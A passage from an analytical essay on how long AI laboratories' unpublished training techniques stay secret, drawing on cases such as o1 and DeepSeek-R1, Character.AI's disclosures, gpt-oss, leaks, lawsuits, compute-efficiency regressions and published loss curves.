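The evidence about AI itself is limited to a handful of cases in which a hidden technique came out, because no AI laboratory has opened its files the way the US patent office did in 1945. Few of these techniques came out for reasons clearly unrelated to whether a rival had found them.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known AI secret that a rival later found is OpenAI's method for training reasoning models. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI had the method by November 2023. It released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, together with a paper on its method. About a week later, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

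The method therefore stayed unpublished for about fourteen months. For the last four, rivals could see from o1 that a method of this kind worked.

Chen could make this comparison only because DeepSeek had published. If DeepSeek had used the same ideas without disclosing them, the method would have been a silent multiple, and outsiders might still think that only OpenAI had found it. Other companies did keep quiet. *DeepSeek*, a commentary on R1's release, quotes Dario Amodei's remark that Anthropic, DeepSeek and "many other companies" had found that this training greatly improves performance on tasks such as mathematics. Amodei also confirmed that Anthropic was working on reasoning models, although it had not yet released one. Outsiders learned of these other companies from a passing remark that Amodei might never have made if R1 had not attracted so much attention.

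It is hard to say how independent any of them were. OpenAI and the White House's AI adviser suggested that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, though O'Brien and Chan (2025) noted in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* that neither had disclosed specific evidence. Chen's statement could be true even if DeepSeek did distill them, because a developer can work out a training method independently and still take some of its data from a rival's model.

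The word "some" in Chen's statement also leaves open how many of OpenAI's ideas DeepSeek missed. Suppose OpenAI had ten important ideas and DeepSeek found six of them. Chen could safely confirm those six, because they were in DeepSeek's paper, but had good reason not to mention the other four. An outsider would then know of six ideas, all rediscovered, when the true rate was 60%. The bias that affects the record as a whole can therefore affect a single case too.

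The publication of R1 also prevented any later rediscoveries. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) said that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. So we know roughly how long the fastest rivals took, but not how long the slower ones would have needed.

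### Character.AI's two disclosures

Character.AI, a chatbot company that used to train its own models, described how it ran them cheaply in a post dated 20 June 2024, *Optimizing AI Inference at Character.AI*. The company was answering more than 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, so these methods must have been very valuable to it.

Most of them shrink the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a language model can continue a text without processing all of it again. For each token (a word or part of a word), the cache takes up:

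bytes per token = 2 × layers with their own cache × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Brandon, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Transformer Key-Value Cache Size with Cross-Layer Attention*, tested a model with 20 layers, 16 key-value heads of size 128 and two bytes per number. Its key-value cache takes 163,840 bytes per token. Multi-query attention, which uses one key-value head instead of 16, reduces this to 10,240 bytes, and also sharing a cache between each pair of neighbouring layers reduces it to 5,120.

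AI News reported that Character.AI had made its cache more than twenty times smaller by using multi-query attention in every layer, sharing caches between layers, and having only one layer in six attend to the whole text. The other layers attended only to the most recent 1,024 tokens.

Multi-query attention had been public since 2019, and GPT-3 had already mixed layers with short and long attention ranges. Sharing between layers was newer, but Brandon and colleagues, a group from MIT and IBM, had published it on 21 May 2024, thirty days before Character.AI's post. They found that sharing within pairs of layers raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) only slightly, from 13.54 to 13.60.

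This was most likely a real multiple discovery. Developers normally build such a change into a model before training it, and thirty days is very little time to read a paper, train a new model and deploy it. Character.AI probably had the technique first, but it isn't known when the company began using it, so the length of its lead is also unknown.

It is also unclear why the company disclosed it. The company published the post voluntarily, but the academic paper had just removed much of the reason for secrecy. If the paper prompted the post, the case has the same defect as GCHQ's disclosure of public-key cryptography.

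Brandon and colleagues also name two other recent attempts to save memory. *You Only Cache Once* lets the whole second half of a model reuse one set of keys and values, and DeepSeek-V2 compresses them. So four groups worked on the same bottleneck at about the same time and found at least three different solutions. A strict count of rediscoveries would include only one technique, found by two groups. But a lab with a secret technique loses its advantage if a rival saves as much memory another way, even if nobody rediscovers the technique. Counting rediscoveries can therefore overstate how long secrets stay valuable.

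Getting the benefit took the right layout as well as the idea. By September 2024, Rajput, Sheng and colleagues had trained several variants of Character.AI's design (*Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention*). When the only cache covering the whole text came from the first layer, the model handled long texts about as badly as one in which every layer attended only to nearby text. It did much better when a deeper layer produced such a cache. A rival who had heard of the idea but tried the wrong layout could easily have given up on it.

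Even a published technique may spread slowly. Raschka writes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that the small versions of Google's Gemma 4, released in 2026, were the first popular models in which he had seen shared caches, though he could see only designs that developers had made public. ZenML's *LLMOps database* reports that Google had licensed Character.AI's research and hired 32 of its researchers, including the entire pretraining team, so Google may also have learned the technique directly from Character.AI.

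Character.AI's second disclosure, in December 2025, is the closest thing in AI to the end of a secrecy order. *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining* (Kim, 2025) lists several methods from the company's early training work. Co-founder Noam Shazeer invented one of them, Squinch, which compresses gradients to six bits each. Gradients are the numbers that the computers in a training cluster exchange to update the model. Another method keeps small values from becoming zero when a model stores its numbers at low precision.

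By then the company had little use for these methods. Willison (2024) quoted a statement on 2 August 2024 in which the company said it would rely more on other developers' models. The pretraining team left for Google around the same time, so the methods were probably at least sixteen months old when they were disclosed. No rival seems to have prompted the disclosure.

The timing therefore introduced no bias, but the choice of methods may have, since Character.AI could still leave out anything it or Google valued. Outsiders also don't know which of the methods rivals already had. Compressing gradients was an old idea, but another laboratory may or may not have been using the same six-bit scheme without disclosing it.

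### What gpt-oss gave away

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Such a release necessarily discloses a model's architecture, because nobody can run the weights without knowing how the parts fit together. Raschka, who wrote *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, spent several days going through the code, and other engineers rebuilt the models.

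OpenAI's gpt-oss models turned out to have mostly familiar parts. *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch* shows that the smaller model shares most of its components with Qwen3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both use a mixture of experts, in which only a few of the model's many sub-networks process each token. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS* also lists layers that attend only to nearby tokens and YaRN, a published method for handling longer texts. The least familiar part was a learned term in the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. This term allows part of the model to pay attention to nothing. OpenAI's model card compared it to ideas that others had already published.

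One explanation is that OpenAI had no important architectural secrets by 2025. The other is that it had some but left them out, knowing that every competitor would examine the models in detail.

Suppose an observer starts with a 50% chance that OpenAI had such secrets, and thinks it would have left them out of an open release with probability w. After seeing only familiar parts in the release, the observer should put the chance of secrets at w / (1 + w). If w is 80%, this is 44%, so the release hardly changes the observer's estimate. If w is 20%, it is 17%, so the release is fairly strong evidence that there were no secrets.

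Two considerations suggest that w was below 100%: OpenAI wanted the models to compare well with Chinese ones, and reusing a design takes less work than preparing a special one for release. But leaving out a technique does little harm to the released models if it helps only in much larger ones, and such techniques may be the most valuable. A value of w well above one half seems reasonable, given how little OpenAI had published about its closed models.

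The weights also show very little about training. Two models with the same architecture can differ greatly if their developers used different data or a different reinforcement learning recipe, and the model card described the data and the recipe only in general terms.

### The GPT-4 and Claude Code leaks

Leaks can reveal techniques that a laboratory chose not to disclose. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design when it released the model in March 2023. On 20 June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that it was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed* reports that Soumith Chintala of Meta backed this up the same day, and that Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin had hinted at it the day before.

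Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, gave a longer account on 10 July, and its details soon leaked from behind the paywall. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), it described a model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token. Both accounts put the total at nearly 1.8 trillion parameters (8 × 220 billion and 16 × 111 billion), but they disagree on the number and size of the experts. OpenAI had confirmed neither, so the leaks are better evidence of the general approach than of the details.

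The general approach predated GPT-4. According to *Mixture of Experts*, a technical primer, the idea dates from 1991, the routing of inputs to a few chosen experts from 2017, and a simplified version for transformers from 2022. GPT-4 had finished training by August 2022, so OpenAI kept its use of the idea secret for at least ten months. It hid both the knowledge that a mixture of experts worked at that scale and the engineering that made it work.

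Patel and Wong thought OpenAI was keeping the design closed because "what they've built is replicable", and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and others to match it soon. Their remark suggests that replicable secrets can be worth keeping, since hiding a design may be the only way to stay ahead for a while if rivals can copy it as soon as they know it.

Later users of the approach do not count as rediscoverers. In August 2023, *airoboros LMoE* (Willison, 2023) described an open-source program as the first open implementation of the pattern GPT-4 was rumoured to use. Mistral released a mixture of experts, Mixtral, that December. Both came after the leak, and the basic idea had already been public for decades.

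On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool, by including a debugging file in a routine update (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the cause was developer error, according to Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*. Rivals' discoveries did not prompt the disclosure, so in this respect the case is as good evidence as the release of the wartime patents.

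The code was the software around the model, so it showed how the tool manages memory, coordinates several agents and checks commands for safety, but not how Anthropic trains Claude. *Inside Claude Code* names two unreleased features, Kairos and autoDream. *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* argues that this software, rather than the model, sets such tools apart. The evidence does not fully support that claim, because the code does not show how well the software would work with a weaker model.

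The leak would still allow an unusually fair count, because an investigator could list every important mechanism in the code and check which ones competing tools already had before 31 March. Part of this comparison could be done without inside access, since OpenAI and Google had published the source code of their own command-line coding tools in 2025. Later versions of competing tools would be useless, because developers copied the leaked code and translated it into other programming languages almost at once.

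### Trade-secret suits

Lawsuits could in principle provide better evidence than leaks. Independent development is a defence against a claim of trade-secret theft, so a company accused of stealing a technique has a strong reason to prove that it already had the technique, and its internal records could reveal a silent multiple.

The main AI case never got that far. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and then OpenAI, which had offered Li a job. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential material that could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of research, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. It also claimed that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and in techniques for refining a model after its main training, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade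 secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

This is xAI's claim, and the court never tested it. If it were true, OpenAI, which pioneered reasoning models, would have fallen behind a much younger rival within a year of releasing o1. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without allowing xAI to amend its complaint. heise online's *AI secrets* explains that the complaint was insufficient even if its allegations were true, so the court did not need to examine whether Li's interview slides contained trade secrets. The separate case against Li was still going on.

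The public filings give only categories. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* lists Grok's source code and architecture, its training and tokenization methods, computing cluster design and data centre cooling. An outsider can't tell from this list what any technique was, let alone whether OpenAI had it too. US courts let companies file the details of trade secrets under seal, because a public filing would destroy the secret. Even after a full trial, the public might therefore learn the verdict but very little about the technique.

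It is also hard to prove that a company used a stolen trade secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that a stolen file's influence on a finished model is difficult to trace. Courts sometimes rely instead on how quickly the defendant developed its technology. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, an expert testified that a new company could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks since a former employee had left the plaintiff. Such testimony is effectively an estimate of the minimum time for rediscovery, and similar estimates for AI training methods would be very useful if they became public.

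More suits are coming, but not all concern AI techniques. Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI is about consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. In October OpenAI alleged in turn that a former employee had taken files about an unreleased AI product to Apple.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Researchers could estimate how many secrets laboratories hold with the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For laboratories' secrets, disclosures would be one catch and leaks the other.

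Suppose that outsiders know of 40 secrets from disclosures and 20 from leaks, and that 8 are on both lists. Then 8 of the 20 leaked secrets, or 40%, were also disclosed. If leaks are a fair sample of all secrets, laboratories must have disclosed about 40% of the total. Since they disclosed 40, the total is about 100:

estimated total = disclosed × leaked / both = 40 × 20 / 8 = 100

Outsiders know of 52 different secrets (40 + 20 − 8), so about 48 remain hidden.

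The estimate is too low if the same secrets tend to be both disclosed and leaked. This is likely, because techniques behind famous products attract journalists, and companies may eventually choose to answer questions about them. The table shows 200 secrets, 80 conspicuous and 120 obscure. Within each group, disclosure and leaking are independent.

| | Secrets | Disclosed | Leaked | Both (rounded) |
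|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 80 | 36 | 18 | 8 |
| Obscure | 120 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 20 | 8 |

The two lists look the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, but the true total is 200.

Secrets with no chance of appearing on either list do not affect the estimate. If laboratories held another 500 techniques that nobody would ever disclose or leak, the lists would still contain 40 and 20 techniques, with 8 on both, and the estimate would still be 100.

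The estimate can also be too high. Once a laboratory has published a technique, there is nothing left to leak, and after a leak it may see no point in confirming the details. Both effects reduce the overlap between the lists. If only 2 secrets were on both lists instead of 8, the estimate would rise to 400.

The real AI cases are far too few for the method, as the main ones show:

| Technique | Time hidden | Idea already public? | Found by a rival? | Why it came out |
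|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning method | About 14 months | Ingredients were | Yes, at least in part | A rival published |
| Character.AI's shared caches | Unknown | For 30 days | Yes | Voluntary post |
| Character.AI's Squinch | Probably 16 months or more | General idea was | Unknown | Company had changed course |
| Softmax term in gpt-oss | Unknown | Similar ideas were | Similar ideas, yes | Open release |
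| GPT-4's mixture of experts | At least 10 months | Yes | Others had published the idea | Leak |
| Claude Code's internal design | Up to about 13 months after launch | Partly | Not yet counted | Accident |

Four of these came from disclosures and two from leaks, and none is clearly on both lists, so the formula divides by zero. One could argue that gpt-oss, a mixture-of-experts model, confirmed OpenAI's use of that technique. That would make five disclosures, two leaks and one overlap, and the estimated total would be 10. A common correction for small samples adds one to each count before applying the formula and subtracts one from the result. It gives 14 without the overlap and 8 with it, so one doubtful judgement nearly halves the estimate.

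The total depends even more on the choice of unit. Claude Code's half a million lines could count as one secret or fifty. Even a reliable total would not show what share of the secrets others had rediscovered independently.

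## What can be measured while the techniques stay secret

Nobody can count secret techniques until they are revealed, but it may be possible to estimate their combined effect. A secret technique lets its owner build a better model with the same amount of computation, or an equally good model with less. If researchers know how much computation went into a model and how well it performs, they can look for performance that the computation does not explain. Some of it may come from unpublished techniques.

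How a hidden technique shows up depends on how widely it is used. If one company uses it in all its models, those models will consistently do better than expected for their computation. If every leading company has found it, they all improve together, and outsiders can hardly tell it from one they all learned from a paper. If a company uses it in only one model, that model's better performance looks like luck.

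### The MIT study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried this with 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, and estimated the computation that went into training each model ("compute") with a standard rule:

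compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to about 8 × 10²³ operations.

They then fitted a regression in which a model's score depends on its compute, when it came out, who made it and whatever is left over:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y / (1 − y)). Log-odds account for how little room a model with a score of 95% has to improve. With a slope of 0.79, ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%, and a score of 80% to about 90%.

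The developer effect is what Mertens and colleagues call secret sauce. Dividing it by the slope turns it into a saving in compute:

compute factor = 10^(developer effect / 0.79)

A factor of 10 means the developer needs a tenth of the compute that a small, little-known developer would need for the same score. The largest factor is about 61. The table gives results for six companies, with rough 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors, holding the slope fixed.

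| Developer | Developer effect | Standard error | Compute factor | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 | 37–99 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13.4 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10.5 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.7 | 0.2–380 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6.2 | 2–19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The estimates are least precise for the companies that matter most to the argument about secrecy. They are consistent with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI being anywhere from less efficient than a typical small developer to hundreds of times more efficient. This is probably because their models are far larger than those of the small developers, so a slight error in the slope produces a large error in the efficiency factor.

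Microsoft's figure is much more precise, but it need not reflect a secret. The developer effect includes good data, skilled engineering and any help from larger models, as well as hidden methods. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by other models, and Phi's total excludes the compute used for those models. This kind of help can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model that taught it, with about 3% of the compute. Microsoft also described its approach in public, so rivals knew the general idea.

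The regression can also miss real secrets. It gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole time span, so a technique that a company found halfway through would appear partly in the effects of individual models. Those effects are so large that, among models from the same developer and after allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Silent multiples would be mixed with everything companies had published in the period effect, which was worth a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods.

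### How much of the frontier is compute

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The figure comes from breaking down the scores of the best models in the first and last periods. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's score in the first period and 88% of GPT-4.5's in the last. The study estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, so it would be surprising if anything else had mattered more.

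This result mainly describes how the frontier moved over two years. Two rivals who release models in the same month may have used similar amounts of compute, so a modest difference in technique could decide which model is better. By the study's figures, OpenAI used compute a little over twice as efficiently as Meta. That advantage accounted for only 0.3 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds, but doubling compute efficiency was worth $40 million a month in the earlier invented example. Secret techniques can therefore be worth hiding even if they contribute little to the frontier's advance.

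The slope is also uncertain. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, the estimate fell from 0.79 to 0.47. With the lower slope, the same growth in compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or roughly 70%, whereas with the main estimate it would account for more than the whole rise.

The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data do not cover the compute that such models use while they reason. The main estimate therefore excludes the technique behind them, which is the best-known example of a valuable AI secret. Including these models reduced the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, although scale remained the largest factor.

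### If the compute estimates are wrong

Closed companies rarely publish the number of parameters or tokens in their models, so the study relies on outside estimates for many of them, including 49 models from the website LifeArchitect.AI. An error in these estimates has a simple effect. If the recorded compute for all of a developer's models is k times the true figure, the regression expects too much of them and understates the developer's efficiency by the same factor:

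true compute factor = k × estimated compute factor

The slope does not change in this case, because the same error in every model shifts only the developer effect. If outsiders had overstated Anthropic's compute threefold, its factor would be 26 instead of 8.7. With a tenfold overstatement it would be 87, the highest in the table.

There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

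These remarks mainly concern models from 2026, and the MIT data end in March 2025, so they do not show that the study's figures are wrong. But they are a good reason to test how much an error would matter. The next table again divides up the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, this time assuming outsiders overstated the compute for all of OpenAI's models. The figures are in log-odds, and the first column does not quite add up because of rounding.

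| Source of improvement | As estimated | Compute overstated threefold | Compute overstated tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute remains the largest source even with a tenfold error, so the study's central conclusion is fairly robust for the period it covers. The finding that the developer plays a small role is much less robust, because that role doubles with a threefold error and more than triples with a tenfold one.

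Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said much the same as Kaplan. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that, according to McCandlish, Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers but cannot see their training data to check. A company in this position can know that it has good techniques without knowing whether anyone else lacks them. McCandlish also acknowledged that publishing the compute figures put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since laboratories usually keep them secret.

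The statement covers only "most" models, and a reply in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models could therefore have used more than 10²⁶ operations. So we can't tell from the statement how efficiently the company trained its best models.

### The loss curves

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that does not depend on outside estimates at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to reason and follow instructions. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a text the model has not seen, take the probability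 that it gave to the correct token, then average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

A lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while later models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%. At a loss of 0.76, which OpenAI associates with groundbreaking results in mathematics, that probability is 47%.

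METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The data give the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

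The acceleration is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. That change came long before 2026, though, so it cannot easily explain a bend in the graph in February 2026. The set of test code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement.

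Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December. The two companies test their models on different text, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). They therefore can't tell from the curves which company's models predict text better, let alone which company has better techniques.

Kaplan also warned that loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives the figures behind this warning. They use Anthropic's index of overall capability (AECI), a version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

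| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning method raised the index by more than 15 points between GPT-4o and o1 but left the loss unchanged. Someone watching only the loss curve in 2024 would have missed one of the most valuable secrets in the industry, so a flat curve is not evidence that a laboratory has found nothing.

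### Progress without causes

A steep curve is also hard to interpret, because loss can fall when a company buys more computers, collects better data, reads a useful paper or discovers something that nobody else knows. Raschka would like to see the same plot against compute. That would at least show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, but it wouldn't separate the effects of public methods from those of secret ones.

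Even if a company proved that a secret technique had caused the whole drop, the curve would not show whether rivals had the same technique. Two laboratories whose losses fall at exactly the same rate may have found the same technique independently, which would leave neither with an advantage to protect. But each may instead have a technique the other lacks, and then both would have an advantage to protect.

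The timing of an acceleration is slightly more informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, about a year later.

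If so, the index would give a rough measure of how long OpenAI kept the full benefit of its method. A year would be much longer than the four months DeepSeek took to publish R1 after o1 appeared. Anthropic may have understood the idea early and needed the extra time to apply it at scale, in which case the lag would be more in using the technique than in discovering it. Both kinds of lag matter to a company deciding what to keep secret.

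But many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems now doing much of the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, which METR calls substantially uncertain. Other companies have capable AI researchers too, so they may share this cause. On that account, the acceleration would be very weak evidence about whether Anthropic has techniques that its rivals lack. The curve fits both explanations about equally well.

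### Subtracting what is public

Another approach starts with the whole industry's progress. Researchers estimate how much more efficient training has become in total, then remove the part that published techniques can explain. Compute-efficiency gains multiply, so removing one means dividing:

residual = total gain / gain from published techniques

A residual well above 1 would seem to show that secret techniques were doing a lot of work.

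The best available figure for the denominator comes from Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe and a public training dataset, then trained models on different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses are not comparable between models trained on different data. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

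The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so together they make a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year.

Estimates of the total are much less settled. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues put it at a factor of 3 a year, and a December 2025 study by another team led by Ho put it at 6 with its main method and 20 with an ordinary regression, according to Epoch AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least compute. Its median estimate is 16 a year and its weighted average about 60. Dividing each of these estimates by 1.9 gives the residual.

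| Estimate of total progress | Total gain per year | Residual per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 3.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, ordinary regression | 20 | 11 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 8.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 32 |

Each estimate is also quite uncertain. The 2025 study's main method gives values from 2 to 50, depending on the model family, which would put the residual between about 1.1 and 27.

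Much of the residual must come from something other than secret techniques, even in the moderate estimates. A residual of a factor of 3.2 a year compounds to about 1,000 over six years. For secret techniques to explain all of it, companies would have had to make training a thousand times more efficient with methods they never published, during a period when they published most of what they did until about 2022.

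### What else is in the residual

Scale is one candidate, because some published techniques help more as training runs get larger, and researchers who measure them in small experiments will subtract too little for them. The clearest evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. As Epoch AI summarises the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000.

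An analyst who divided 20,000 by the measured 26 would get a residual of nearly 800, although every technique involved was public. Most of the gain came from two of these techniques, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws. The 20,000 is very uncertain, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the extrapolation covers another five orders of magnitude. Patel and Han's experiments have the same limitation, since they used a millionth of the compute in a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Patel and Han also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, and their factor of 3.7 does not include this.

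A company could remove some of the effect of scale from its own efficiency figures by testing its new methods at the older, smaller scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025, then a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the older methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tries the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the older methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. Outsiders cannot run this test for a closed company because they don't have its methods.

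Differences in training data can make the residual too large or too small. The leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, including purpose-built tasks for reinforcement learning, while Patel and Han used only public collections. Data that a rival could also buy therefore inflates the residual, even though it isn't a secret technique. A private method for filtering that data would be one. But Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost anything. If they are right, their factor of 12.0 is too high for frontier models, and dividing by it makes the residual too small.

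Errors in compute affect the residual less simply than they affect the MIT study. If outsiders always overstate compute threefold, the error cancels out, because the rate of progress depends on the ratio between one year's figure and the next, but a growing error does not cancel. If outsiders had the right figure two years ago and now overstate compute threefold, they understate progress by a factor of about 1.7 a year. A measured total of 6 should then be about 10, and the residual should be 5.5 instead of 3.2. The overestimates Kaplan mentioned would have this effect if the estimates for earlier Claude models were more accurate than those for recent ones, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

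Distillation raises the total too. A model that learned from a stronger one seems to have used very little compute, because researchers count only its own training run. Much of its efficiency may come from copying, and a method that relies on the model trained with the least compute at each level of capability is especially likely to pick a distilled one.

With all these terms, the residual looks more like this:

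residual = secret techniques × effects of scale × unmeasured data gains × errors in compute × distillation

The figure of 3.2 could come entirely from secret techniques. It could equally be the product of secret techniques worth a factor of 1.2, scale effects worth 1.6, data worth 1.4 and remaining errors worth about 1.2. Some of the factors could be below 1, so a residual of exactly 1 would not prove that there were no secret techniques.

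One of the estimates of the total is also a poor starting point for finding out how much companies' secrets are worth, because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on that estimate, calls the assumption clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that it could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

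Testing published methods in larger runs and using the companies' own compute figures could narrow the residual, but would still give only a total for the industry. A residual of 1.2 a year could come from one company with a large lead, or from five companies that had all found the same things.

### Inspectors who see but cannot tell

Inspectors inside a laboratory can examine its methods directly instead of inferring them from results. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that, on well-specified tasks, the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

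METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material was confidential and might speed up "other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but it found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

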